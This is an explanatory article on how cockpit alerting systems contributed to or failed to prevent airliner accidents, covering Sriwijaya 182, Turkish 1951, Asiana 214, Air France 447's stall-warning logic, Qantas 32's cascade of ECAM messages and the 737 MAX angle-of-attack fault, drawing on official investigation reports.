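Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500, crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. As the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle commanded less power, but the right thrust lever did not move, according to FlightGlobal's account of the Indonesian findings. The left lever kept moving back, so thrust became increasingly uneven. Schroeder (2021), in *UPRT Preliminary Thoughts on Sriwijaya 182*, a set of personal notes by an FAA specialist, writes that uneven thrust makes the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which rolls it. The autopilot was supposed to be turning right, but the aircraft began to roll left.

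The autothrottle computer had a protection against uneven thrust, called the cruise thrust split monitor. When thrust is uneven, the autopilot has to deflect the roll controls, including the spoilers, to hold the wings at the intended angle. The monitor uses the spoilers' position to detect uneven thrust and disconnect the autothrottle before the imbalance becomes dangerous. The investigators believed that an erroneous spoiler signal had kept it from doing so in time.

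Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash* reports that the autopilot disconnected at 10,700 feet and the autothrottle disconnected five seconds later without a command from the crew. The pilots moved the levers nine seconds after that. According to a summary of *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, the aircraft hit the sea 23 seconds after it began to descend. The monitor therefore acted less than 20 seconds before impact.

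If the autothrottle had disconnected on time, the levers would still have been apart and the pilots would still have had to correct them. But the imbalance would have stopped growing, and the disconnection might have drawn the pilots' attention to the levers while the roll was still small.

TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) reported that maintenance logs listed 65 autothrottle problems since 2013. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the levers themselves. That reasoning holds when the autothrottle is switched off, since the pilots then know they must control thrust. An autothrottle that moves only one lever is more dangerous than none because the pilots may not realize they need to take over.

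### What would have closed each gap

The autothrottle in the Amsterdam accident needed logic that compared the two altimeters. Boeing's newer autothrottle, made by Rockwell Collins, had software that blocked the landing mode when the two heights differed by more than 20 feet. New aircraft had it from 2006, but about 1,200 older ones, including the accident aircraft, had a different make of autothrottle and could not use the software. The Dutch Safety Board's tests showed that even with this software, the landing mode could still come on wrongly in some cases.

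Such a comparison would not have helped on Asiana 214, where the sensors were accurate and the alert needed to come earlier near the ground. On Sriwijaya 182, the thrust monitor needed either a check on its spoiler signal or a second source for it. The 737 MAX accidents also involved dependence on a single input, with erroneous angle-of-attack data setting off several alerts at once.

A good low-speed alert works whatever the reason for the low speed. It could have helped the Turkish crew without identifying the altimeter fault, and the Asiana crew without explaining HOLD. It would have done little for the crew of Sriwijaya 182, where the first signs of trouble were in the thrust levers, the engine instruments and the roll angle.

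### Shouldn't pilots watch the speed themselves?

Speed is among the first things a pilot learns to monitor, and all three investigations criticised the crews for poor monitoring. Turkish 1951 had three pilots in the cockpit, and the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet ready to land. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the Asiana crew had relied too much on automation they did not fully understand, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that the Indonesian investigators blamed complacency and confirmation bias, saying the pilots believed the aircraft was turning right as commanded.

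Experience also gives Boeing's 2004 judgement some support. Boeing had reports of about a dozen cases in which a false height triggered the landing mode. Crews usually notice the problem, and only Turkish 1951 ended in a crash. Another alert would also arguably make pilots rely even more on automation.

But monitoring fails in predictable ways. A 2004 British study cited by the Dutch Safety Board found that people have more trouble noticing a fault in a system that is usually reliable. The speed display may also make problems harder to notice. On the round dials in older cockpits, a pilot could see from the needle's position that something was wrong, but the newer moving tape has to be read, which takes more time and attention. The captain of Turkish 1951 called out "500 feet" from one side of his display while the other side, at the same eye level, showed a speed about 19 knots too low.

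The Dutch Safety Board found that the speed warnings on Turkish 1951 met the certification criteria, including those on timing, but were not enough to make the crew recognise the loss of speed early. If both findings are right, the criteria were too weak, and telling pilots to monitor better does not fix them. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says the Dutch report played down Boeing's design choices. The report's main conclusion does focus on the crew, although its analysis calls the autothrottle design unsafe.

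Pilots should watch the speed, and they usually do. An alert is needed for the few approaches when everyone in the cockpit is looking elsewhere. A visual cue on the display they are neglecting is a poor backup, and a sound is more likely to get their attention.

### Low-speed alerts since 2010

The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing, the FAA and EASA assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective. The FAA had already asked an industry working group in April 2010 how much time crews need to avoid a stall warning or a large loss of speed, and what would make an alert instantly recognisable. The task first covered new designs, and the FAA later extended it to standards for retrofitting existing aircraft.

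After Asiana 214, the working group took up the NTSB's request as well. According to the catalogue entry for the NASA paper *Response Timing*, the FAA asked NASA for help with human factors, including how quickly crews respond to alerts. The group then recommended that the FAA change section 25.1303(c), which already requires a warning for excessive speed, to also require an alert when the aircraft is "slow and close to the ground". The proposal allows for designs that automatically protect against low energy.

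As of October 2026, this still appears to be only a recommendation. Even if the FAA adopts it, the new design standard would mainly affect new aircraft types, and the many 737s and 777s in service would need a separate retrofit requirement. Boeing's changes after the Amsterdam accident were narrower. In July 2009 it told airlines that a bulletin was coming on software that compares the two altimeters, for aircraft with the Rockwell Collins system. It was also investigating a similar change for the older autothrottles.

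The hard part of any such rule is choosing the threshold. An alert that sounded as soon as speed fell below the selected value would have warned the Turkish crew 24 seconds before the stick shaker did. It would also sound needlessly on many gusty approaches, where the speed dips and recovers. Taking height and thrust into account eases that trade-off, because a small loss of speed at 500 feet is a much stronger sign of trouble with the engines at idle than with the engines already accelerating. But the alert then depends on a reliable height reading, and at Amsterdam an alert fed by the left altimeter alone would have received a reading of −8 feet.

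## Why did the stall warning of Air France 447 stop while the aircraft was stalled?

On Air France 447, a validity check rejected evidence of a real stall, whereas the check at Amsterdam had accepted a false height. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings failed at 35,000 feet, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled within about a minute. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

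The stall warning stopped because its logic worked as designed. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When it stopped, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

### The 60-knot rule

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeds a critical value. Normally the A330's flight control computers keep the angle below that value, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers reject the airspeed readings, they switch to alternate law, a simpler set of control rules without this protection. The pilots then depend on the stall warning, which consists of a cricket sound, the master warning light and a synthetic voice repeating "stall".

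The warning logic worked in four steps:

1. Three sets of sensors supplied three airspeeds and three angles of attack.
2. If all three airspeeds were below 60 knots, the logic treated all three angles as invalid.
3. It compared the highest valid angle with a threshold that depended on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
4. If the angle exceeded the threshold, the warning sounded. If no valid angle remained, the warning could not sound.

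The second step was meant to prevent false warnings, because angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to measure correctly. When an aircraft is taxiing to the runway, for example, little air flows past the sensors to align them, and the crew do not need a stall warning.

The stall warning stopped because the stall drove the measured airspeed below 60 knots, and a reading that low turned the warning off. Such a reading looks like a sensor fault, since 60 knots is far too slow for a 205-tonne airliner in flight. Airspeed comes from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the air entering them, and they read too low when the air comes from well below the nose. At the end of the flight, Air France 447 was moving over the ground at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, the air was meeting it from that direction at roughly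 150 knots.

BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011) explains that the system also rejected the airspeeds when they were below 30 knots. Investigators said the warning stopped at angles of attack never encountered in flight tests, according to the aviation magazine *Flying*, which may be why testing had not exposed the problem.

### Lowering the nose brought the warning back

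A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, and the stall warning should stop once the angle of attack is safe again. In the deep stall, the A330's warning gave the opposite feedback. When the pilot raised the nose, the measured speed dropped, the angle-of-attack readings became invalid and the warning stopped. When he lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the readings became valid again. The angle of attack had fallen somewhat but was still far above the threshold, so the warning sounded again.

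After the warning first stopped, every valid angle of attack was at least 35 degrees, while the warning threshold at low speed was about 10 degrees. The pilot would therefore have had to keep the nose down through a long period of renewed warnings before the aircraft recovered and the warnings stopped.

The BEA counted ten restarts of the warning after 2:11:45. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the alarm sounded more than 70 times, a total that presumably includes each repetition within an activation. The investigators found that at least twice the pilot appeared to have responded to a renewed warning with nose-up input. The angle of attack then increased, the measured speed fell and the warning stopped.

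This doesn't prove that he pulled back to stop the noise, since he had also made nose-up inputs while the warning was sounding continuously. But if either pilot was judging his actions by their effect on the warning, it would have led him to the wrong action.

### What the crew heard, second by second

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying from the right seat, and the other was monitoring from the left. Times are in UTC.

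| Time | Alerts and displays | Crew and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnection warning | The right-seat pilot takes control and soon raises the nose |
| 2:10:08 | Flight director bars vanish | The left airspeed becomes abnormal |
| 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 | Stall warning, for less than a second each time | The nose is still rising |
| 2:10:16 | Airspeeds unreliable | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
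| about 2:10:20 | Altitude alert starts and continues for 31 seconds | The aircraft climbs and the monitoring pilot reads ECAM messages |
| 2:10:26 | Flight director bars return with a climb target of 6,000 ft/min | The monitoring pilot soon asks his colleague to descend |
| 2:10:47 | The bars return again, with a climb target of 1,400 ft/min | One pilot cancels the master caution |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
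| 2:11:42 | Stall warning still sounding | The captain returns |
| 2:11:45 | Stall warning stops, then restarts ten times before impact | The aircraft falls through about 35,000 ft |
| 2:14:17 | Ground proximity warnings, "sink rate" and then "pull up" | The aircraft is still stalled |
| 2:14:28 | – | The recordings end |

In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, the altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for two. The altitude alert, a chord known as the C-chord, signals a departure from the selected altitude. It was accurate, and the climb it signalled was slowing the aircraft, but the BEA concluded that it also saturated the cockpit with sound.

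A pilot could have silenced the chord with the master warning button, but that button was not lit. The master caution button beside it was lit, and one of the pilots pressed it after the chord had sounded for about 27 seconds. He may have been reacting to the light, or he may have pressed the wrong button while trying to stop the chord.

The first two stall warnings were so short because of the same airspeed failure. The warning threshold falls as the Mach number rises, and in cruise it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack. When ice made all three Mach values abnormally low, the threshold probably jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped. The investigators calculated that with correct Mach values, the first warning would have continued for about five seconds and another would have followed for two.

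The frozen probes then recovered, and about 15 seconds into the continuous warning, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots. The speeds became invalid again around the time the captain returned, this time because of the extreme angle of attack. The pilots therefore had a correct speed in front of them for roughly half a minute, but they had little reason to trust displays they had just seen fail.

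### Why ECAM never named the airspeed failure

The aircraft's computers detected the airspeed problem within seconds. The flight control computers had a check for blocked Pitot probes that switched them to alternate law if the airspeed they were using dropped by more than 30 knots in one second. Other computers compared the airspeeds and stopped using those that disagreed.

ECAM showed the crew that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost, but no message indicated that the measured airspeeds were inconsistent. According to the BEA, several systems had identified the origin of the problem, but each generated messages only about how it was affected. This is an alert cascade, in which one failure sets off many alerts as each affected system reports its own symptom.

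The display also changed quickly as messages with different priorities arrived. It had seven lines for messages, and a green arrow appeared when some did not fit. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to think flying too fast was the main danger.

The crew needed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for switching off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then setting a known combination of pitch and thrust that keeps the aircraft at a safe speed. No ECAM message directed the pilots to this procedure, so they had to recognise the situation and remember what to do. Their simulator exercise a few months earlier had not taught them to connect ECAM messages with unreliable airspeed, because it simulated the airspeed failure without any such messages.

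A clearer message could have confirmed that the loss of airspeed explained the other failures, and named the procedure. The monitoring pilot already knew part of this, since he said "we've lost the speeds" only 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. But he went on reading ECAM and later changed the source of the attitude data as well as the air data, which suggests that he was unsure how much had failed. It is less certain that a clearer message would have changed how his colleague flew, since the steep climb had already begun.

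The investigators studied 13 earlier airspeed failures on A330s and A340s in cruise and found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. All the aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits, so pilots could survive the failure without diagnosing it if they kept the pitch and thrust reasonable. This good record hid the fact that crews were not using the procedure, which the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had counted on to limit the risk.

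### Guidance that contradicted the stall warning

The flight director uses two green bars in the centre of the main flight display to show pilots where to point the aircraft. If the horizontal bar is above the aircraft symbol, the pilot should raise the nose. The bars disappear when the computers no longer have enough valid data to calculate their positions.

After an airspeed failure, the A330's autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button, but the flight director bars return by themselves about a second after enough sources become valid again. Two matching speeds can restore the guidance even if both are wrong. In two of the 13 earlier events, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds matched but were incorrect.

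On Air France 447, the flight director bars vanished and returned several times. Before the failure, they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, the flight director's target had been reset to match the climb the pilot had mistakenly begun. The bars now guided the aircraft to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, close to its actual rate. The mode display showed the change, but neither pilot called it out, and the bars looked the same as before.

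Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, the flight director bars returned with a target of 1,400 feet per minute and indicated slightly more nose-up pitch. The pilot therefore had guidance to raise the nose when the warning required him to lower it. The BEA considers it likely that the flight director influenced him, and notes that the bars could have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which he would have known from the stall procedure for takeoff. The bars' return may have made them more credible, because pilots could assume that displayed guidance was valid.

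The evidence for this is incomplete because the recorder did not store the position of the bars, and the investigators had to reconstruct it from partly unknown speeds. His inputs matched the guidance for a time before the continuous warning, when the bars indicated a lower nose and he lowered it. But his colleague was also asking him to descend, so the match doesn't show that he was following the bars.

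### Why did nobody mention the stall warning?

Neither copilot mentioned the warning after it began sounding continuously, nor did the captain when he returned. With no survivors to interview, the BEA could only hypothesize from the recordings and the behaviour of other crews.

The pilots may not have taken in the stall warning. The altitude alert had filled the cockpit with noise, both men had much to read, and people absorbed in a visual task can miss clearly audible sounds. This seems more plausible for the monitoring pilot, who was anxiously calling the captain back, than for the pilot at the controls, who selected full thrust as the warning began and later asked whether he had done so. Selecting full thrust fits the stall procedure he had learned for low altitude, although he may also have been reversing the thrust reduction he had made a few seconds earlier.

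The pilots may instead have heard the warning and disbelieved it. It sounded briefly twice in the first seconds, which could have seemed like a fault, and pilots tend to discount alarms that seem unreliable. After the first activation, the monitoring pilot asked "what is that?", which the investigators take as a sign that he thought the warning irrelevant. In other airspeed failures, crews who heard the stall warning often found it surprising and inconsistent with the situation. If the flying pilot had not noticed the change to alternate law, he may also have believed the aircraft still could not stall.

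The crew could not tell from the display whether the aircraft was stalled. A red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will sound, but it disappears when the flight control computers reject the airspeeds. The master warning light was still available, but it also comes on with many other alerts.

The third hypothesis is that the pilot thought the aircraft was flying too fast. Air noise, the shaking caused by the stall and an arrow on the speed display that briefly indicated acceleration could all have suggested this. Some training material linked such shaking to stalls but also, wrongly, to excessive speed. About 51 seconds into the continuous warning, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", then pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. This is the best direct evidence for any of the three hypotheses,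 but it doesn't show what he believed when the warning began.

These explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may apply to each pilot. Some crews do respond to the warning. In five of the 13 earlier events, the crew deliberately descended after a stall warning. On a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up after the probes iced over, but they pushed it down strongly when the warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

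### Was it already too late?

By the time the warning became intermittent, the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA judged that it was "doubtless already too late" to recover control. Elsewhere, however, the BEA says that an extremely determined crew that understood the situation well might have managed it, but only such a crew.

The 60-knot rule can explain only part of the accident, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without prompting the right response. The crew missed their best chance to recover while the warning was still working. Shortly after the shaking began, a simple nose-down input would have been enough to return the aircraft to normal flight, according to remarks by the lead investigator, Alain Bouillard, reported by AIN.

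The rule hindered the captain's understanding the most. He returned three seconds before the continuous warning stopped, and from then on the warning stopped and started regardless of whether the aircraft was stalled. He had to diagnose the problem from instrument readings that made little sense to him, and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened. A continuous warning would have given him a better clue, though perhaps still too late.

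### Two recommendations and a disputed rule change

The BEA addressed both alerting problems in recommendations to EASA. It asked EASA to study whether crews should get a dedicated warning when specific monitoring, such as the check for blocked probes, is triggered (FRAN-2012-049), and to require a review of how the stall warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low (FRAN-2012-051). In two related recommendations, it asked for reviews of when the flight director bars should return and what they should show during a stall warning. It also asked EASA to determine when a visual stall indication should be mandatory alongside the sound.

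None of these recommendations was binding. European law required EASA only to tell the investigators what it had done or was considering in response. The changes the investigators could already report in 2012 mainly concerned the probes, training and procedures. Air France had replaced its Pitot probes and added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude stall warnings. Airbus had recommended similar training. EASA had restricted the use of the older probes and told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot.

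In a pilots' forum exchange with DozyWannabe (2012), Owain Glyndwr claimed that EASA had already dealt with the 60-knot problem through CS 25.207(c), part of its certification rules for large aircraft. Under the sentence he quoted, "stall warning must continue until the angle of attack is reduced" to about where the warning began. He said EASA had introduced this sentence after the accident, but a pseudonymous post is weak evidence for when or why it entered the rule. The investigators were still asking for a review in July 2012, so they evidently did not consider the matter closed.

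The quoted requirement would still rule out the way the warning stopped on Air France 447. The warning began at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and no valid reading after it first cut out was below 35, so the warning would have had to sound until impact. A system could comply by keeping an active warning on when the angle readings become invalid, until a valid reading shows that the stall is over. But if a sensor failed after a brief, genuine warning, the crew could be left with a false alert that does not stop.

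Another option is to apply the 60-knot check only on the ground. An airliner in flight almost always has enough air flowing over its angle-of-attack sensors, even when its Pitot probes are blocked or the aircraft is stalled, so a measured speed below 60 knots is a poor reason to reject the angle. This change would require a reliable signal that the aircraft is on the ground. That signal can fail, as the MD-80 takeoff warnings showed, but if it wrongly showed the aircraft in flight, it would cause false stall warnings on the ground and leave the warning available in the air.

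## How did the crew of Qantas 32 cope with dozens of failure messages?

The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The crew of Qantas 32 faced much wider damage, but they had an hour and three quarters before they landed. Their Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010, carrying 469 people. About four minutes after takeoff, one of its four engines burst. The pilots worked through the messages that followed and returned to Singapore, and investigators recorded no injuries on board.

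### One burst disc, 650 damaged wires

ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traces the burst to a cracked oil pipe in engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. Leaking oil caught fire and heated a turbine disc until it broke away from its shaft, sped up and flew apart. A large piece went through the front of the wing and a fuel tank, and a smaller piece went through the fairing under the fuselage. The debris damaged about 650 wires, as well as ducts carrying hot air from the engines. Some systems had back-up wires under the fuselage, but the fragments hit both wiring routes, so several systems lost their main and back-up wires together.

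Many of the aircraft's monitors still worked, and they produced a cascade of alerts about hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, fuel and engine control.

The crew saw the indicated fluid level fall in Green, one of the A380's two hydraulic systems, and ECAM messages required them to shut the system down. Investigators later found that no fluid had leaked. The debris had cut the wires that carried the level and pressure readings, so the low-level message was a false alert. Airbus told the ATSB that every message matched an actual condition of the aircraft and was therefore valid, but that is true of this message only in the sense that there was a real fault in the wiring.

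Once the Green hydraulic system was off, though, the crew lost more ailerons and spoilers, the flaps moved at half speed, and the landing gear had to drop by gravity. It is unclear whether they could safely have left the system on, since the damage had also cut their control over engine 2's pumps.

But the wiring damage suppressed the fire warning, which came on for only two seconds. Oil was burning in the housing of engine 2, and the debris had disabled one of the two detection loops and part of the other, leaving working detectors only around the fan. A passenger reported seeing flames for five or six minutes, probably from this fire, which went out by itself.

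### How ECAM presented the messages

The pilot who is not flying reads each step of an ECAM procedure aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. The crew finish one procedure before starting the next, unless a higher-ranked message interrupts it. If a message disappears, they may drop its procedure.

Captain Richard de Crespigny flew the aircraft, mostly on autopilot, while the first officer worked through the ECAM messages. Three more pilots sat behind them. According to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), de Crespigny had a standing order for the pilots in the second row to look up if everyone in front was looking down, and down if everyone was looking up.

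The ATSB reconstructed the likely order of events from several recorders and the pilots' memories. Times are in UTC.

| Time | ECAM and aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01:08 | First message: turbine overheat in engine 2 | – |
| 02:01:11 | The disc bursts | The captain holds altitude and heading |
| 02:01:30 | Nearly all warnings reset, then return 27 seconds later | The first officer starts the ECAM procedures |
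| 02:02:25 | Fire warning for two seconds | The crew soon shut down engine 2 |
| 02:09:56 | A Yellow hydraulic warning is waiting in the list | They open the engine page to check whether ECAM is working |
| 02:12:06 | – | They open the hydraulic page and decide to trust ECAM |
| 02:18:05 | The aircraft enters the holding pattern | They continue the procedures, some of which reappear |
| 02:37:31 | The list is clear and the status page appears | They review the remaining systems for seven minutes |
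| by 03:13:43 | All required ECAM actions are complete | They begin preparing to land |
| 03:46:47 | The aircraft touches down | – |

The crew told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. The first pass through the list took 36 minutes, and the ATSB reports that all the initial procedures took about 50.

Some of that work was repetition. When the crew reset the computer that manages the fuel, as a procedure required, ECAM again displayed fuel procedures they had already completed. An advisory about low oil in engine 2 also kept returning after they had shut that engine down, when it was only a nuisance alert.

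### Why the counts differ

The ATSB's narrative describes a "multitude" of messages without giving a total. It lists 17 items that the pilots remembered, several of which cover more than one message, such as "multiple fuel system messages". Flight Safety Australia reports that de Crespigny estimated more than 120 checklists. A reader who wrote to him on his book's website (QF32.aero, *QF32 Book*, 2012) gave a figure of 200 "ECAMs" from memory, without the book at hand.

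These figures aren't directly comparable, because the ATSB's list groups messages by system and the captain was counting checklists. It is unclear from his estimate whether he counted a procedure again each time it returned, which would raise his total. Over 50 minutes, 120 checklists would average 25 seconds each. The crew had the fuel page open for eight minutes straight, so if the estimate is right, many of the checklists must have been very short or repeats.

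The cockpit voice recorder could have helped settle the matter, but it kept only the last two hours of sound. The debris had cut engine 1's control wires, so the crew could not shut the engine down after landing. The recorder therefore kept running and recorded over the sound of the burst and everything the pilots said while working through the list.

### Where the crew doubted ECAM

The Yellow hydraulic warning puzzled the pilots because the damage was on the left side of the aircraft and the right engines power the Yellow system. They wondered whether ECAM had failed, but after comparing the system pages they decided this was unlikely and chose to follow the procedures as displayed. They disconnected both hydraulic pumps on engine 4, whose monitoring wires the debris had cut. Engine 3 alone kept the Yellow system at normal pressure for the rest of the flight, so following a doubtful message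 did little harm.

The crew were more cautious with fuel. The second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel streaming from the left wing. The engine failure procedure had included starting a fuel transfer. When more fuel messages appeared, the crew decided against any further transfer because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact.

The damage found later supports that decision. The tank that fed engine 2 leaked about 5,000 kg of fuel in flight. Transferring fuel from the tail tank would have sent roughly half of it into the leaking tank. The emergency transfer from the outer wing tanks worked only on the right side, and no logic prevented it from unbalancing the aircraft. The crew also risked little by leaving the fuel where it was. In Airbus's simulator tests after the accident, pilots kept control with every fuel imbalance they tried.

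De Crespigny later wrote on his website that the crew doubted many fuel and hydraulic checklists, and that many were wrong because sensors had failed. This may be compatible with Airbus's statement that all the messages were valid, because a message can reflect a real fault while its procedure is written for a different one. In QF32.aero's *Photos*, he puts the A380's database at 1,220 checklists. That gives more than 740,000 possible pairs, so designers can hardly have checked how every pair works together.

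Amid the many alerts, the pilots also missed a call from the cabin. Cabin crew who had seen the damage used the emergency call, which lights a lamp on the overhead panel and sounds a horn. The pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it. The ATSB judged that this delayed information that could have been important but did not make the flight unsafe. Rosenkrans (2013), in *Presence of Mind*, reports that the cabin manager, Michael von Reth, reached the pilots on a later call, and the second officer then went to look.

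Von Reth also had many alarms to deal with in the cabin. He told his staff to disregard any indicated fault unless they could see that it was real, still present and significant. This reduced their workload, but pilots following the same rule would have disregarded most ECAM messages, because they cannot see a hydraulic pump or a fuel valve from the flight deck.

### The landing calculation and the alerts on approach

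The pilots used a computer application to check whether the runway was long enough. It multiplied the normal landing distance by a factor for each failed system, and then by a safety coefficient *c* to allow for differences in pilots' technique. Up to the maximum landing weight, it applied *c* once per failure, so that with *n* failures the distance was

D = d × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ × cⁿ.

Above that weight, it applied *c* only once. With an invented coefficient of 1.05 and nine failures, applying *c* once per failure adds 55% to the distance (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55), while applying it only once adds 5%.

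The additional pilots entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight of 391 tonnes, although the aircraft weighed about 41 tonnes more. The application returned no result because the calculated distance exceeded the 4,000-metre runway. When they entered the actual weight, it showed that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare, so a heavier aircraft appeared to need less runway. The ATSB found the method overly conservative and warned that it could lead a crew to delay landing or divert unnecessarily. Airbus released a corrected version in 2011.

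The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that it could have stopped in 2,300 metres with maximum braking throughout, which the crew had not needed.

Three more alerts came during the approach and landing, and Airbus found all three genuine. A spoken low-energy alert, which calls for more thrust, sounded at 1,000 feet and again at 362 feet, and de Crespigny added thrust both times. A stall warning followed at 3 feet, just before touchdown. De Crespigny responded correctly to the low-energy alerts even after more than an hour of messages whose meaning he had to question. This was probably easier because each alert required one familiar action and he did not have to work out the cause first.

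Flight-phase inhibits also kept some alerts from the crew, including the one for the loss of the brakes on the left wing landing gear. ECAM held back several other messages until the aircraft had slowed below 80 knots on the runway. Others stayed hidden even after the aircraft had stopped, because they normally appear five minutes after the last engine shuts down, and engine 1 ran for another three hours, until firefighters drowned it with foam.

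### What would two pilots have had?

Much of what saved the flight did not depend on the size of the crew. The aircraft remained controllable and had enough fuel to wait despite the leak, and the autopilot worked until the final approach. The weather was good, and the crew could hold within 30 nautical miles of a long runway. Two pilots would also have divided the main work the same way, with one flying and the other working through ECAM.

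The captain, de Crespigny, and his first officer had three other pilots with them in the cockpit. HindSight (2019), a safety magazine, says the flight normally carried three pilots, so the second officer was part of the usual crew. The other two were check captains, one assessing de Crespigny on a routine check and the other supervising the assessment. The five pilots had about 72,000 flying hours in total, 26,000 of them flown by the captain and first officer. The three other pilots inspected the damage, made announcements to passengers and calculated the landing distance, which left the captain and first officer free to fly and deal with ECAM, the system displaying the failure messages.

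The ATSB concluded that the captain and first officer would probably have responded in a similar way on their own. They might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks, but the ATSB thought this unlikely to have affected safety. It based this conclusion on reasoning rather than a test. Airbus's simulator session after the accident was not designed to examine how crews respond to ECAM, and it simulated failures of whole systems, whereas the debris had cut individual wires.

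### Did the alerting system work?

One reading is that the aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, helped the crew cope. It ranked the messages, so the pilots did not have to decide which of dozens of failures to deal with first. They worked through the whole list and landed safely. The ATSB found that they had managed the event as a competent team, in line with standard procedures.

The other reading is that the crew could manage the list only because the cockpit held more pilots than usual. *Airbus A380 weighs man and machine on the scale of fallability* (2010), a blog commentary written a month after the accident, imagines how pleased the regular crew must have been to have two more A380 captains with them. It offers no evidence that fewer pilots would have failed. The ATSB explains its more favourable judgement by noting that Airbus's procedures and the crew's training required them to complete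 the prescribed tasks before trying to land. But that requirement was also a weakness, because a longer list meant more time in the air with a leaking wing, and a smaller crew might have needed longer still.

Qantas 32 is evidence that ECAM can help a crew work through dozens of failure messages only when the failure leaves time to spare. ECAM put the procedures in a workable order, but none of its messages indicated that flying debris had cut wires in several systems. The crew inferred this from the system pages and the view from the cabin, and reported that they had only begun to understand the effect on the aircraft by the time they finished the procedures. If the fire had spread or the leak had been faster, they might have had to land before reaching the end of the list, and they could not have used ECAM's ranking to determine which of the remaining procedures were safe to skip.

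The ATSB did not find that there were too many messages. It said in its 2011 interim report that it was examining how the damage affected crew workload, according to its page on the investigation, but none of its recommendations concerned ECAM. Its most relevant points were the finding that errors in the landing application could add to a crew's workload and the observation about the cabin call. The investigation therefore did not establish how long two pilots alone would have needed for the same list, or how much time they would have saved if ECAM had grouped the messages by cause.

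## How did one faulty sensor produce conflicting alerts on the 737 MAX?

Flying debris had damaged many systems on Qantas 32, so most of the messages reflected real faults. The engines and flight controls on the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were sound, but one wrong angle-of-attack reading was enough to produce a stall warning, false speeds and altitudes, and repeated nose-down movements.

Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about five minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

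### The path from one angle to many alerts

A vane on each side of the MAX's nose turns with the airflow to measure the angle of attack. The left vane supplies the computers behind the captain's instruments, and several of them use the angle in other calculations. For example, the computers calculate airspeed and altitude from air pressure and correct both for the angle of attack. A wrong angle therefore gave the captain a wrong speed and altitude even though the pressure sensors worked.

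The table combines accounts from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Lion Air 610.

| System using the wrong angle | Effect of the error | What the pilots saw, heard or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | It calculated that a stall was near | The captain's stick shaker, for most of the flight, and a low-speed band above the current speed |
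| Air data | It miscorrected the captain's speed and altitude | Lower readings on the left, with the messages IAS DISAGREE (airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (altitude) |
| Elevator feel, which sets how heavy the controls are | Pressures in the system differed | A FEEL DIFF PRESS light on the Lion Air flights |
| Flight director | It calculated a false pitch target | Guidance on the captain's side to lower the nose |
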